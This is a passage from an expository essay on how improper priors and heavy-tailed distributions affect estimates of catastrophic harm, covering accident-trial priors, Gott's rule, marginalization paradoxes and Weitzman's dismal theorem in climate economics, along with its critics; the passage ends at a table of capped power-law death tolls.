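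A common compromise is to make the prior uniform in log p, which means a density proportional to 1/p, and to cut it off at some smallest value ε. For small p this is nearly the same as Haldane's prior, but the total weight is finite. The chance of an accident in the next trial is now the integral of (1 − p)⁸⁰ from ε to 1, divided by the integral of (1 − p)⁸⁰/p over the same range. For small ε this is very close to

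(1/81) / (ln(1/ε) − 4.97),

where 4.97 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80. For ε = 10⁻⁶ the divisor is 13.82 − 4.97 = 8.85, and the answer is 0.14%. For ε = 10⁻¹² the divisor is 22.67 and the answer is 0.05%.

| Prior on p | Chance in the next trial | Expected deaths in the next trial | Chance of an accident in the next 80 trials | Expected wait, in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2% | 12 | 50% | infinite |
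| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 6 | 29% | infinite |
| Uniform in log p, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.14% | 1.4 | 8% | 113,000 |
| Uniform in log p, ε = 10⁻¹² | 0.05% | 0.5 | 3% | 44 billion |
| Haldane | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |

The difference between 0.14% and 0.05% comes entirely from ε, because the data enter the formula only through 1/81 and 4.97, which are the same for both cut-offs. Eighty event-free trials cannot help to choose ε, since such a run has a probability of at least 99.99% whether p is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². With the lower cut-off, about 60% of the posterior weight lies on values of p below 10⁻⁶, all of which the higher cut-off excludes.

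The estimate for the next trial changes slowly as the cut-off shrinks. An analyst would need a cut-off of about 10⁻⁵⁶ to bring it down to 0.01%. The expected wait is far more sensitive, rising by a factor of about 390,000 between the two rows.

One accident would remove most of this disagreement. If it happened in trial 81, the estimated chance of an accident in trial 82 would be 2.4% under the uniform prior, 1.8% under Jeffreys's, and 1.2% under Haldane's and both cut-off priors. The highest and lowest estimates would then differ by a factor of 2, down from 22 before the accident.

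Proper priors can have this weakness too. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the choice of prior matters a great deal when the true probability is around 1/n or smaller. In its example, an analyst expects p to be about 0.1% and picks a beta prior with that mean (a = 0.01, b = 9.99). About half of the prior's weight lies below 10⁻³¹. Even if the true value is 0.1%, intervals computed from the posterior contain it only about 10% of the time. After 80 quiet trials, the estimate falls ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.011%, even though such a run would have a 92% probability if p were 0.1%.

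Jeffreys had a different complaint, that the uniform prior makes general laws too hard to confirm. After 80 trials without an accident, it still gives even odds of an accident in the next 80. He proposed reserving some weight for the two extremes, that the event always happens or never does, and considered giving each about a quarter. With the remaining half spread uniformly, the chance of an accident in trial 81 is only 0.03%. The expected wait is infinite because there is now a positive probability that the accident never happens.

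### Gott's rule for how long things last

The astrophysicist Richard Gott applied an improper prior to a case with even less data, where the only thing known is an age. Let T be the total lifetime of something that has lasted for t₀ so far. As Ord recounts the argument, Gott starts with a prior proportional to 1/T, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude. The age rules out all lifetimes shorter than t₀. If the observer has arrived at a random moment in the lifetime, an age of exactly t₀ has a probability density of 1/T, because a longer lifetime offers more moments at which to arrive. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T² beyond t₀, so that

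chance of lasting beyond t = t₀/t.

The posterior is proper. Its median is 2t₀, so the thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Its mean is infinite because the tail exponent is 1.

Gott applied the rule to the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years old. The rule gives a 95% chance that extinction will come between 5,100 and 7.8 million years from now. Under the rule, the chance of extinction within the next century is about 0.05%, and the expected number of years remaining is infinite. If every future year has the same value, the expected loss from even that small chance is also infinite, by the reasoning about disasters in the previous section.

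The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that this derivation is wrong. The chance of finding something in progress at a random moment is proportional to its lifetime T, and that factor of T cancels the 1/T in Gott's likelihood. Learning the age then only rules out lifetimes shorter than t₀, and the rest of the prior keeps its shape. Gott's formula follows only if the prior is proportional to 1/T², which is also improper. With the 1/T prior that Gott used, Caves's analysis leaves a posterior proportional to 1/T beyond t₀. The total weight of that posterior is infinite, so it gives no answer, whereas Gott's derivation gives an infinite expectation from the same prior and age.

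Gott's supporters can point to a good record, but the rule's 95% intervals are very wide. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 Broadway shows running on the day Gott's article appeared in 1993 had closed by 2016, all within those intervals. In an earlier article, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves noted that the interval for *Cats*, which had been running for 3,885 days, went from 100 more days to 415 more years.

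Caves also offered Gott a bet on six dogs, each more than ten years old. The rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves would bet $1,000 per dog that it would die sooner, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from Caves's full list of 24. All six had died by 2008. Caves accepts the rule only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale, such as the normal lifespan of a dog. The infinite mean depends on there being no such scale, however long. It is much harder to know this than to know that a show may well run for another year.

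### Calculations that contradict each other

Even when an improper prior gives a proper posterior, the result may conflict with another calculation that looks equally sound. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid found such conflicts in 1972 and published a fuller analysis with James Zidek in 1973. Statisticians call them *marginalization paradoxes*, because they arise when someone averages over a parameter of no interest.

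Stone and Dawid's first example, which Taraldsen and colleagues work through, concerns two components with constant but unknown hazard rates. The second has the rate φ, and the first has the rate θφ, so θ says how many times as hazardous the first component is. The first lasts for a time x and the second for a time y. Anna and Ben both want to know θ:

- Anna looks only at the ratio z = y/x, whose distribution depends on θ and not on φ. Her posterior for θ is proportional to the prior on θ multiplied by θ/(θ + z)².
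- Ben uses both times, puts a flat improper prior on φ and averages over it. His posterior is proportional to the same prior on θ multiplied by θ/(θ + z)³.

Ben's answer also depends on the data only through z, so both seem to have used the same information about θ. With proper priors, their answers would have to agree.

The disagreement can determine whether an expected harm is finite. Suppose both components last one year, so that z = 1, and both analysts use the prior 1/θ. Anna finds that the chance of θ exceeding t is 1/(1 + t), while Ben finds 1/(1 + t)². The chance that the first component is more than nine times as hazardous as the second is 10% for Anna and 1% for Ben. If the harm is proportional to θ, Anna's expected harm is infinite and Ben's is finite. They would agree if Ben replaced his flat prior on φ with 1/φ, but he can't tell from his own calculation that he should.

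Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié discuss another kind of conflict, called *strong inconsistency*. In a 1985 example from Fraser, Monette and Ng, θ is an unknown whole number. The observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down (with 1 in place of 0 when θ is 1). Suppose an accident happens in the third case. Its probability is 1/3 for every θ. But under a flat prior on θ, each x leaves three equally likely values of θ, and the accident has happened in at least two of them, so its posterior probability is at least 2/3 whatever x is.

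No proper prior can do this, because the average of 1/3 over all values of θ must equal the average of the posterior probabilities over all values of x. The flat prior favours large values of θ over small ones without limit, although it looks neutral. For example, it gives whole numbers with eleven binary digits twice the total weight of those with ten.

### The infinite fair lottery

A flat prior on the whole numbers amounts to a lottery with infinitely many tickets, all equally likely to win. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a lottery. Its axiom of *countable additivity* requires the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes to add up to the probability that one of them happens. Some ticket must win, so the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, but the sum is infinite if they all have the same positive probability and zero if they all have probability zero.

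Bruno de Finetti proposed keeping the lottery by dropping the axiom. Under *finite additivity*, probabilities have to add up only over finitely many outcomes, so every ticket can have probability zero while some ticket is certain to win. Jeffreys had already accepted something similar for the prior 1/σ on a positive quantity σ. Read as a probability distribution, this prior gives probability zero to every finite range that stays away from zero, and Jeffreys replied that an event with probability zero can still be possible.

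The consequences for harm estimates are serious. Suppose ticket 1 does a harm of 1, ticket 2 a harm of 1/2, ticket 3 a harm of 1/3, and so on. Every ticket does some harm, but the expected harm is zero because, for any positive amount, however small, all but finitely many tickets do less harm than that.

An improper prior can also give opposite conditional probabilities, depending on which quantity is known. Suppose two independent lotteries are held, and an accident happens if the second winning number is larger than the first. Once the first number is known, only finitely many tickets in the second lottery have numbers that are no larger, so the accident has probability one. If the second number is known instead, the same argument gives the accident probability zero. An insurer would therefore set very different premiums depending on which number it learned first, and it would know this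 before learning either.

### Treating improper priors as limits

The physicist Edwin Jaynes blamed such paradoxes on careless handling of infinity. He held that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and that an analyst should calculate with proper priors first and take the limit at the end. He maintained that Anna and Ben had in effect started from different prior information, so their answers ought to differ. Stone, Dawid and Zidek agreed that infinite quantities need to be limits of finite ones. According to Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, the actual disagreement was over which kind of limit to take.

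Jaynes held the data fixed and let the prior change. If no outcome does more harm than M, and two posteriors never differ by more than d in the probability they give to any event, their expected harms differ by at most Md. So when an improper prior yields a proper posterior, a sufficiently wide proper prior gives nearly the same expected harm. This guarantee fails for unbounded harms, because two nearly identical posteriors can give enormously different expected harms. It also fails for Haldane's prior after 80 trials in which the event never occurred, because there is no proper posterior to converge to.

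Stone objected that an approximation can work for any fixed data and still fail for the data one should expect. In his example, a measurement x has a normal distribution around θ with a standard deviation of 1, and the improper prior is proportional to e^(aθ) for some nonzero number a. The posterior is centred at x + a. One can approximate this prior by normal distributions with mean an and variance n, and for any fixed x their posteriors approach the one centred at x + a. But someone who held the nth of these priors would expect x to be near an, which is far from zero when n is large. For measurements in that region the proper posterior is centred near x, so the improper prior is a good approximation only for data that this person would almost never see.

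Stone therefore required the approximation to be good on average over the data expected under the proper prior. Wallstrom showed that posteriors that pass this test avoid the marginalization paradox. For a harm estimate, passing means that the improper prior stands in for beliefs someone could actually hold. The usual priors for an unknown location or an unknown scale pass, which explains why improper priors cause little trouble in everyday work. Improper priors apparently fail the test in most of the problems with several unknown quantities that had led to inconsistencies.

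Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved that a strongly inconsistent prior can never pass the test. When the flat prior is compared with any proper prior in the example with the whole number θ, the largest gap between their posterior probabilities for the same event averages at least 1/3. They also found a prior for a normal mean, proportional to 1 + e^θ, that passes a stricter version of the test with one sequence of cut-offs but fails it with another. An analyst who relies on limits therefore needs to say which proper priors the limit comes from.

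### Making every probability conditional

In 1955 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi proposed axioms in which every probability is conditional. The total weight of all outcomes may be infinite. The probability of A given B is the weight of the outcomes in both A and B divided by the weight of B, and it is defined whenever B's weight is finite and above zero. In the infinite lottery, ticket 7 has a 1% chance of winning given that the winner is among the first hundred tickets, but its unconditional chance is undefined. Unlike de Finetti's approach, Rényi's keeps countable additivity.

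The British statistician Dennis Lindley based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory. He withdrew his support in 1973 because of the marginalization paradoxes, according to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017). Gunnar Taraldsen and Bo Lindqvist developed the theory further in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), which gives a condition that guarantees a proper posterior from an improper prior. Taraldsen and colleagues later extended the theory to improper posteriors.

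They also respond to the paradox that troubled Lindley, arguing that Anna's formula gives the distribution of θ for known z and φ. She dropped φ from the condition because it did not appear in the result. That step is valid for probabilities, but it can fail when the total weight is infinite. Ben's formula gives the distribution of θ for known x and y, so the two results are conditional on different quantities and do not conflict.

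In this theory, Haldane's posterior after 80 quiet trials still contains usable information. The data have reduced the weight on values of p between 0.1% and 1% by about a quarter, relative to values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Given that p is at least one in a million, the chance of an accident in the next trial is 0.14%. The posterior can also serve as the prior for later data. If an accident happens in trial 81, the posterior becomes proper and gives a 1/81 chance of an accident in trial 82, the same result as processing all 81 trials at once.

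Taraldsen and colleagues conclude that an improper posterior may mean only that more data are needed. They also argue that improper priors do not represent ignorance, since any prior contains information. Until an accident happens, their theory gives a harm estimate only for a stated range of p. Someone deciding whether to run trial 81 must still choose the smallest p to take seriously, and the 80 accident-free trials provide almost no evidence about whether that should be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

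## What does Weitzman's dismal theorem prove?

What Weitzman called the *dismal theorem*, a much-debated result in the economics of climate change, centres on an improper prior. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption to people living about two centuries from now. He found that the amount has no upper limit if nobody knows how widely future consumption could vary and nothing stops it from falling towards zero.

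### The price of a sure unit

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and the future. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is C. He works with its logarithm, Y = ln C, which is 0 if consumption stays the same, about −2.3 if it falls to a tenth, and about −4.6 if it falls to a hundredth.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has little. In the utility function that economists use most often, its value, or *marginal utility*, is C^(−η) = e^(−ηY), where C is consumption and Y = ln C. The exponent η is the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, and Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of its original level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

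The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one sure future unit is then

price = β × (expected value of e^(−ηY)),

where β is a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts the future for being later. If Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). This is finite for every s, but it grows very fast. With β = 1, μ = 0 and η = 2, it is 1.02 for s = 0.1, 7.4 for s = 1, and 66 million for s = 3.

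In the model, Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and s is a scale parameter whose value nobody knows. Weitzman likens s to *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which multiplies the effect of human emissions. He used 22 published studies, plus an allowance for carbon that warming would release, to put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and the theorem does not depend on them.

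### How the normal distribution becomes a Student-t

Weitzman gives s a prior density proportional to s^(−k). Any prior that does not depend on the unit of measurement must have this form, and it is improper for every k. A larger k puts less weight on large values of s, so he treats k as a measure of prior knowledge. People then see n independent observations of Y, which loosely represent the findings of n studies. He assumes they already know μ, to keep the algebra short.

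If Z is normal, the likelihood of the observations is proportional to s^(−n) × e^(−nν/(2s²)), where ν is their average squared distance from μ. Multiplying by the prior gives a posterior proportional to

s^(−(n+k)) × e^(−nν/(2s²)).

The exponential factor removes the excess weight near s = 0, and it approaches 1 when s is large. The posterior is therefore proper if n + k is above 1, and its tail falls like s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the normal distributions over this posterior gives a predictive density for Y proportional to

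[1 + (y − μ)²/(nν)]^(−(n+k)/2).

This is a *Student-t distribution*, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has heavy tails. Far from μ, its density falls like |y|^(−(n+k)). By the usual convention, it therefore has n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, although the paper gives the number as n + k.

With this distribution the price is infinite. As y falls, marginal utility e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while the probability density shrinks only as a power, so their product eventually grows without limit. Averaging over the posterior for s gives the same result. With η = 2, each value of s gives a finite price of e^(2s²), but the posterior weights fall only like s^(−(n+k)), so the average is infinite. This holds for any β above zero. Since the posterior is proper and marginal utility is never negative, the expectation is infinite, not undefined.

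The price would be infinite even if the shock Z had a uniform distribution, which has a worst possible value, instead of a normal one. Each value of s would then imply a lowest possible consumption, but that level approaches zero as s increases, so no positive minimum holds for every s.

The same Student-t distribution also makes expected future consumption infinite, because C = e^Y grows exponentially in the upper tail. But when η is above 1, utility has an upper limit and no lower one, so the upper tail cannot offset the lower tail and expected utility is minus infinity.

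Weitzman credits the core example to the econometrician John Geweke, who published it in a 2001 note. According to Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Geweke showed that expected utility is finite if people know the mean and variance of log consumption, but not if they have to learn both from data. Michael Schwarz had already proved in a 1999 dissertation that an unknown scale parameter gives the predictive distribution a power-law tail. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) describes Weitzman's contribution as combining these two results and interpreting them for climate policy.

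### A floor under consumption

Weitzman set a lower bound D on consumption and asked what happens as D falls. He interpreted D by comparing the end of civilization to the death of an individual. He did not claim that anyone should pay an infinite price.

Suppose a person dies if consumption falls below D, and death has a utility of 0. With η = 2, utility above the floor is 1/D − 1/C. How much extra consumption would this person need in return for a small extra risk of death q? At a consumption of 1, utility is 1/D − 1 and marginal utility is 1, so the answer is about q × (1/D − 1). Weitzman calls the multiplier λ. It is his "VSL-like parameter", named after the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. (It has no connection with the hazard rates written as λ earlier.) For η = 2,

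λ = 1/D − 1, so D = 1/(1 + λ).

Studies of individual choices suggest a λ of very roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. A person with this λ would want 1% more consumption to accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death. For civilization, or for life on Earth, Weitzman thought λ should presumably be much larger. A λ of 1,000 would lower the floor to 0.1%.

The theorem states that, for any fixed n and k, the price tends to infinity as λ tends to infinity. The price is finite for any finite λ, because no outcome counts as worse than consumption at the floor.

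### Why more data do not settle the price

If λ is fixed, the price converges to the value it would have if s were known as the number of observations, n, grows. But if n is fixed, the price grows without bound as λ increases. The convergence is therefore *pointwise* but not *uniform*. Enough data will bring the price close to its known-s value for any given floor, but no amount of data will do so for all floors at once.

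The table gives approximate prices for η = 2, β = 1, μ = 0 and k = 1, when the observations have a standard deviation of 0.5. If s were known to be 0.5, the price without a floor would be 1.65.

| Floor on consumption | Price with 5 observations | Price with 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 30 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 700,000 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10³¹ | 170 |

With 30 observations, the heavy tail hardly matters unless consumption can fall far below one millionth of its present level, which no one could survive. With five observations, the tail dominates at the consumption floor that Weitzman derives from λ = 1,000. The theorem holds in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to decide which is closer to the truth. Weitzman argues that climate change resembles the case with few observations, because people have no experience of such rapid changes in greenhouse gases.

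Weitzman also suggested that the theorem may make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, since averaging over an unknown s already makes people dislike uncertainty more than known risk. This may hold for open-ended catastrophes, but it cannot explain Ellsberg's two urns, because both offer the same expected winnings.

### A prior that falls faster

The infinite limit also depends on the prior. Weitzman says in a footnote that removing it requires a prior that falls faster than any power of 1/s as s grows. The limit is then finite, though possibly very large, and depends critically on the parameters of that prior.

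When Z is normal, the price can be infinite even if the prior on s falls faster than any power. Millner points out that maximum entropy, another standard method for choosing priors, gives an exponential prior for a positive quantity such as s. That prior falls this fast and gives a predictive tail thinner than a power law. But with η = 2 the price is still infinite, because e^(2s²) grows faster than e^(−s) falls. The price is finite only if the prior falls roughly as fast as e^(−2s²) or faster.

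A prior that ends at some largest s would work too, but the price would depend heavily on where it ends. A one-in-a-billion weight adds about 0.07 to the price if it is on s = 3 and about 5 trillion if it is on s = 5. Data from ordinary times could not reliably show whether either value deserves that weight.

Millner also questions whether the scale-invariant prior suits the problem. He sees no good reason why a parameter like climate sensitivity should act as the scale of consumption growth. Nordhaus adds that scientists learn about climate sensitivity mainly from physical principles, which may rule out extreme values, whereas the model assumes they learn by sampling.

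### Paying 83% of consumption

Weitzman gives the example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, he finds that people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk.

The floor is D = 1/1,001, so utility is 1,001 − 1/C. If people don't pay, they have a 99.5% chance of a utility of 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of 0, so their expected utility is 995. If they pay a fraction w of consumption to remove the risk, their utility is 1,001 − 1/(1 − w). Setting this equal to 995 gives 1/(1 − w) = 6, so w = 5/6, or 83%.

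For λ = 100, utility is 101 − 1/C and expected utility without paying is 99.5. Then 1/(1 − w) = 1.5 and w = 1/3, or 33%. In general, for a probability q of ruin and η = 2,

w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

Willingness to pay is about 5% at λ = 10 and 98% at λ = 10,000. It therefore depends heavily on λ, which Weitzman hoped to estimate only to within a factor of about ten.

The chance of ruin in this calculation is exactly 0.5%, with no heavy tail, and the size of the answer comes from the value placed on survival. In a 2011 journal symposium, the economist Robert Pindyck made the related argument that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and that once it has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify paying as much as a heavy-tailed one, or more.

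*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011), from the same symposium, shows how this could happen. Weitzman fitted a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and a thin-tailed normal one to the same median climate sensitivity, 3°C, and the same 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. With greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chances of eventual warming under each distribution are as follows.

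| Eventual warming | Heavy-tailed Pareto | Thin-tailed normal |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5°C | 25% | 29% |
| At least 10°C | 3.2% | 0.1% |

If warming of 5°C already did the greatest harm possible, the normal distribution would give the higher expected harm. If the worst harm began only at 10°C, the Pareto distribution would give about 30 times as much expected harm as the normal. The shape of the tail matters only if harm keeps growing over the range where the two distributions differ.

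Weitzman accepts that thin-tailed models may be plausible. But he argues that a policymaker who thinks a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally likely should lean towards the heavy-tailed conclusions, because wrongly ignoring a heavy tail would do much more harm than wrongly assuming one. He compares this to buying fire insurance when one adviser recommends it and an equally credible one does not. This argument answers people who deny that the tail is heavy. Pindyck makes a different point, that a ruinous outcome can justify expensive precautions even if the tail is thin.

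### Marginal and total willingness to pay

Millner reports that the economists John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected that the theorem concerns only the first tiny unit people transfer to the future. An infinite price for that unit means they should transfer something, but not necessarily everything.

Suppose future consumption is zero with a probability of 0.5% and 1 otherwise, with η = 2 and no discounting. Marginal utility at zero is infinite, so the first sure unit has an infinite price. But if people set aside an amount a that is certain to survive, the worst outcome becomes a and marginal utility there falls to 1/a². The best transfer balances the marginal utility of consumption now and later:

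1/(1 − a)² = 0.005/a² + 0.995/(1 + a)².

The solution is a ≈ 0.107, so people should set aside about 11% of present consumption. If the chance of ruin were one in a million, the figure would be about 0.6%. The price of the first unit is infinite in both cases. In a similar two-outcome example, Karp found that the best transfer is about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe.

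In the 2011 article, Weitzman treats an infinite price as equivalent to being willing to pay all of output to avoid the disaster. In the example, that willingness applies to removing the risk altogether, which is a different purchase from the one with the infinite price. Zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so people would pay any share of output short of all of it to remove the risk, but they would set aside only 11% as a reserve against it.

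Cutting emissions differs from both of these purchases because it makes extreme warming less likely but guarantees no one a minimum level of consumption. Millner therefore rejects the objection as a way of dismissing the theorem. In his extension of the model, spending on emissions cuts changes the whole distribution of future consumption. If the spending thins the tail enough, there is a best level of spending. If the tail stays too heavy at every level of spending, expected welfare is always minus infinity, and the problem applies to the policy as a whole.

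### Nordhaus on the conditions

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepts the theorem's mathematics but argues that it needs very strong assumptions. Marginal utility must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and near-zero consumption must be likely enough to make expected marginal utility infinite, which a heavy tail alone does not ensure.

In his simplified version, the density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^m, so the chance that consumption falls below c is proportional to c^(m+1). Expected marginal utility is finite if and only if this exponent, m + 1, is greater than η. If m + 1 = 3 and η = 2, each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely but raises marginal utility only a hundredfold, so expected marginal utility is finite.

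Weitzman made the much stronger assumption that the logarithm of consumption has a heavy tail. Under a Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom, a fall to 10⁻³⁴ of present consumption is only about 2.5 times less likely than a fall to 10⁻³³. Marginal utility again rises a hundredfold, so here the total is infinite. The total is infinite for every positive η, because far enough into the tail marginal utility rises faster than probability falls.

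To see which kind of tail is realistic, Nordhaus examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of cases. He estimated an exponent of 4.22 for falls of at least 15%, and of 2.36, with a margin of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. Both estimates exceed Weitzman's η of 2, the second only narrowly. (Nordhaus sets the threshold for η one higher because he treats these as exponents of the density, but he estimated them from cumulative frequencies.) He concluded that the historical tail is not heavy enough for the theorem.

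This evidence from past national disasters makes Weitzman's tail on log consumption look too heavy, but it covers countries that collapsed while most of the world did not, so trade and aid were often still available. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. Under it, spending $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid would be justified however small the chance of impact, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. The theorem also doesn't include any policy. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would have no bearing on which policy is best.

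Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus's own models use the same family of utility functions, so if that family behaves absurdly near zero, their results also depend on an arbitrary choice. He agreed that a different utility function or a cut-off removes the infinity, but the price then becomes a large number that depends on where and how the analyst makes the cut. He considered this sensitivity the main problem and the argument over infinity a distraction from it.

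Nordhaus calls the two situations *strong tail dominance* and *weak tail dominance*. Under strong tail dominance, the answer keeps changing without limit as the analyst includes rarer events. Under weak tail dominance, it eventually settles, but rare events still affect it strongly. His evidence is against the strong form, but the sensitivity that worries Weitzman can also arise in the weak form.

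Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether physics limits how much the planet can warm. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is probably no higher than about 12°C. Weitzman had already allowed for such a limit in his 2009 paper. He wrote that even if warming has a limit, nobody knows how much damage extreme temperatures would do, so the loss of welfare remains open-ended for practical purposes.

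### Heavy tails in climate-economy models

Economists estimate climate damage with *integrated assessment models*, which link emissions, temperature and the economy. In the best known of them, Nordhaus's DICE, warming of T degrees reduces output to 1/(1 + 0.002388 T²) of what it would otherwise be. Weitzman points out that 10°C of warming would therefore cost only 19% of output. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, this loss would leave output at 44 times today's level instead of 55, which is equivalent to reducing annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. He notes that Nordhaus never intended the formula for such high temperatures.

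With damages this mild, a heavy tail on temperature has little effect. When η = 2, the loss of utility is proportional to the increase in 1/C, which is 1 with no warming. If carbon dioxide doubles and warming follows Weitzman's Pareto distribution, which has a tail exponent of about 3, the expected value of 1/C under the DICE formula rises by only about 4%.

Weitzman prefers an exponential formula, which would leave e^(−0.002388 T²) of output. At 10°C it gives a loss of 21%, almost the same as DICE, but the expected value of 1/C becomes infinite. Warming of up to 50°C accounts for an increase of only about 6%, and the infinite remainder comes from higher temperatures, which people could not survive. We can hardly distinguish the two formulas using evidence on moderate warming, but we can learn little about any possible future from the infinity that the exponential one produces.

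A model can reach zero consumption at much lower temperatures if its damage function is steep enough. Millner reports that Simon Dietz tested PAGE, the model behind the British government's 2007 Stern Review, and found that consumption could fall to zero within a finite time with a climate sensitivity as low as 3°C. If η is 1 or more, zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so any positive probability of such a scenario makes expected utility minus infinity, even without a heavy tail.

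Millner gives a condition for models in which consumption falls like T^(−γ) at high temperatures but never quite reaches zero. Expected utility is finite only if the tail exponent of T exceeds γ(η − 1). A well-known theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity has a tail exponent of 1. With the DICE value of γ = 2, η must then be below 1.5, so Weitzman's value of η = 2 makes expected utility minus infinity. With γ at about 6.7, an estimate Weitzman made in 2010, η must be below 1.15. If the tail exponent is instead 3, as in Weitzman's Pareto distribution, the condition holds with γ = 2 and η = 2. The result therefore depends on whether the tail exponent is nearer 1 or 3, which is hard to tell from the climate record.

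Timing may also limit warming. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and the time this takes grows with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model that Millner discusses, warming after t years cannot exceed a constant times √t, however high the sensitivity. He accepts that this may rule out a heavy-tailed temperature distribution at any given date. But the limit rises over time, so if consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, there will eventually be a positive chance of reaching that temperature.

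Weitzman warns that computer simulations, which usually estimate an average from a limited number of random runs, can miss the outcomes that matter most. If those outcomes have a combined probability of one in a million, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of missing all of them. He recommends oversampling the worst scenarios and including losses of 99% of consumption or more.

### The choice of welfare function

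Millner argues that the utility function is more open to criticism than the heavy tail. He shows that a broader family of functions, *harmonic absolute risk aversion*, can give finite welfare even when the tail is heavy. One member of this family has a marginal utility of (C + b)^(−η), where C is consumption and b is a positive constant. With η = 2 and b = 0.1, marginal utility never exceeds 100, even at zero consumption. He finds that the tail then has relatively little influence on policy for a plausible range of parameters.

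Weitzman had anticipated this kind of repair. Choosing b, like choosing D, means judging how bad the worst outcomes are, and the answer may depend heavily on that judgement. Millner largely agrees. He thinks the theorem raises an ethical and empirical question about how a society should value catastrophes, which economists cannot settle by choosing a convenient formula.

Millner shows that total social welfare can be unbounded below even if every individual's utility is bounded, because a tiny minority of very risk-averse people can dominate the total. Most people would not pay huge sums to avoid extremely unlikely disasters, which suggests that their own utility has a lower limit, but this may not settle whether social welfare has one. Millner adds that a catastrophe would change the size of the population, whereas Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge outcomes by average utility. Under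 *critical-level utilitarianism*, which counts an additional life as a benefit only if its welfare exceeds a chosen level, catastrophes have less effect on welfare.

### Other catastrophes on Weitzman's list

Weitzman thought the theorem might apply to perhaps half a dozen other dangers. His 2009 list includes biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change the most critical, but said this judgment was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

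Weitzman defended the ranking with two comparisons. Asteroids have a high n because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past impacts. He also estimated that a climate catastrophe was thousands of times more likely than a large impact. Genetically modified crops have a higher k because countless combinations of genes have already undergone natural selection, so modified plants are unlikely to displace wild ones. He did not make a similar comparison for computer systems or say what n or k might be for them.

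## Does a ceiling on harm solve the problem?

A limit on how bad an outcome can be, such as the floor on consumption that Weitzman derived from λ, keeps the expected harm finite. How quickly the tail falls determines how much the expected harm changes when the limit moves.

### A power-law tail with a cap

Suppose a disaster kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills more than x people is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Only M people can die, so any larger number counts as M. For a harm that is never negative, the expectation is the area under the curve showing the chance of exceeding each level x. That chance is 1 up to x = 1, x^(−α) from there to M, and zero beyond M. So

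expected deaths = 1 + (integral of x^(−α) from 1 to M).

If α is 1, the integral is ln M and the expected harm is 1 + ln M. For any other α it is

(M^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α),

which for α = 0.5 is 2√M − 1.

| Tail exponent | Expected deaths, cap of 8 billion | Expected deaths, cap of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 24 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 389 |
| 0.5 | 179,000 | 200 million |

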